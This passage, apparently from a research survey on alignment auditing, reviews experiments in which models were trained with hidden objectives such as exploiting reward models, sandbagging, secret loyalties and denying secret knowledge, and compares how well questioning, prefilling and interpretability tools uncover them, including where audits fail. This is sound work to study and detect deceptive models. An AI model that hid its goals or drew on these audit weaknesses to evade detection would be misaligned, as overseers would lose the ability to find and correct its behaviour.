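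They also looked for privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outsider cannot. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, then trained each model on the other's data to predict the other. A model with privileged access should predict itself better than the other model does. Neither did, so the experiment found no evidence of privileged access, though both models are small and earlier results were mixed.

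### Audits for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to identify it. The first group knows the right answer because it planted the cause. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. In another 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

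Human auditors cannot play the same auditing game twice, so Anthropic built automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the Marks model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it may succeed less often on new cases.

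In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found that questioning a model did better than examining its internals. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One answered according to the user's gender, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and a third gave hints about a secret word. The auditor was a smaller language model that had been told what kind of secret to look for.

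The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's side of the conversation. With these techniques, the auditor identified the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Internal methods also helped, but less. A model may not need to represent its secret while refusing a direct question, so its activations may not contain the secret then. Neither approach worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

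In a control test, the same internal readings from the models before this training helped the auditor little or not at all, so the useful signal came from the planted secret. But the way the researchers planted it affected how well internal methods worked. In an earlier version, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data for two of the models, and internal methods were unrealistically effective on the one with the secret word.

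*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An automated investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools.

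| Extra tool | Access to activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing plain text | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with the same help | No | 58.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

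The value of internal access depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confessing. On models that had received the stronger kind, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

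Factors other than access also affect the comparison. Prefilling and the other sampling techniques did no better than ordinary chat until a second model helped to write the prompts, so much of the best tools' success came from that help. They also go beyond what an ordinary customer can do, since many services don't let users write part of a model's reply. Several of the internal tools read activations from only 50 generic prompts, which may not bring out a behaviour that depends on the topic. Even so, on one model, sparse autoencoders increased the number of runs that detected the opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The improved versions of prefilling and plain-text continuation each detected it in 15 of 16.

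The Marks model may have suited internal tools unusually well. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in it for the biases of reward models that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the topic. When the conversational format was removed, the feature was active in only 1 of the same 100 texts. An auditor reading the activations would therefore keep seeing a concept unrelated to the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues similarly say of their negative result that narrow training often leaves such anomalies, whereas the cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is usually something already in the prompt.

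Other planted behaviours have been much harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five standard questioning techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured, and seldom did when they knew. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studied models with planted clinical biases, the success of questioning correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words. A high success rate may therefore depend as much on how openly the target model reveals its behaviour as on the auditor's method.

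More access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily help detect deception in new cases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers for detecting deception. Access to hidden states did not seem to improve their performance on data unlike their training data, plausibly because the extra detail let them fit the training examples too closely.

### From a habit to a goal

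In most of these audits, the task was to describe a behaviour, such as flattery, rather than the variables that produce it. Researchers have used behaviour to identify which parts of a prompt affect an answer and to uncover some information that a model uses but denies having. Behaviour can also provide evidence that several habits share a cause. The Marks model is the best example of this because researchers later examined its internals.

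One language model's training data included documents about a fictional study, which listed supposed biases of reward models. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these biases, and it began to satisfy the unrewarded ones too. For instance, it often ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, although nobody had trained it to do so. A general tendency to please reward models would explain this, whereas a set of separate habits, each learned from its own reward, would not.

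An intervention on the model's internal features supported that inference. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features related to reward-model biases, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, closing advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% of samples to 6%, and closing advice to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

Training had directly rewarded the model for putting chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "chocolate". The graph attributed this answer mainly to pathways that ran from ordinary cooking features and bypassed the reward-model features. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they had some influence, but most of the effect seemed to come from a separate habit. Someone who saw only the recipe could not have told the habit from the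 goal. The extra verse was better evidence of the goal because training had never rewarded it, but recognising this required knowing about the training as well as the behaviour.

Behaviour can also suggest an internal mechanism without establishing it. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had led researchers to a hypothesis, and found that Claude Opus could guess each hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone. One hypothesis was that a model writing a rhyming couplet chooses the last word of the second line before starting that line. The finished poem cannot confirm this, since a model that looked for a rhyme only at the end could write the same lines. Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis in Claude 3.5 Haiku by activating features for a different final word before the second line began. In a sample of 25 poems, the model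 ended the line with the new word 70% of the time, and it often changed the rest of the line to fit.
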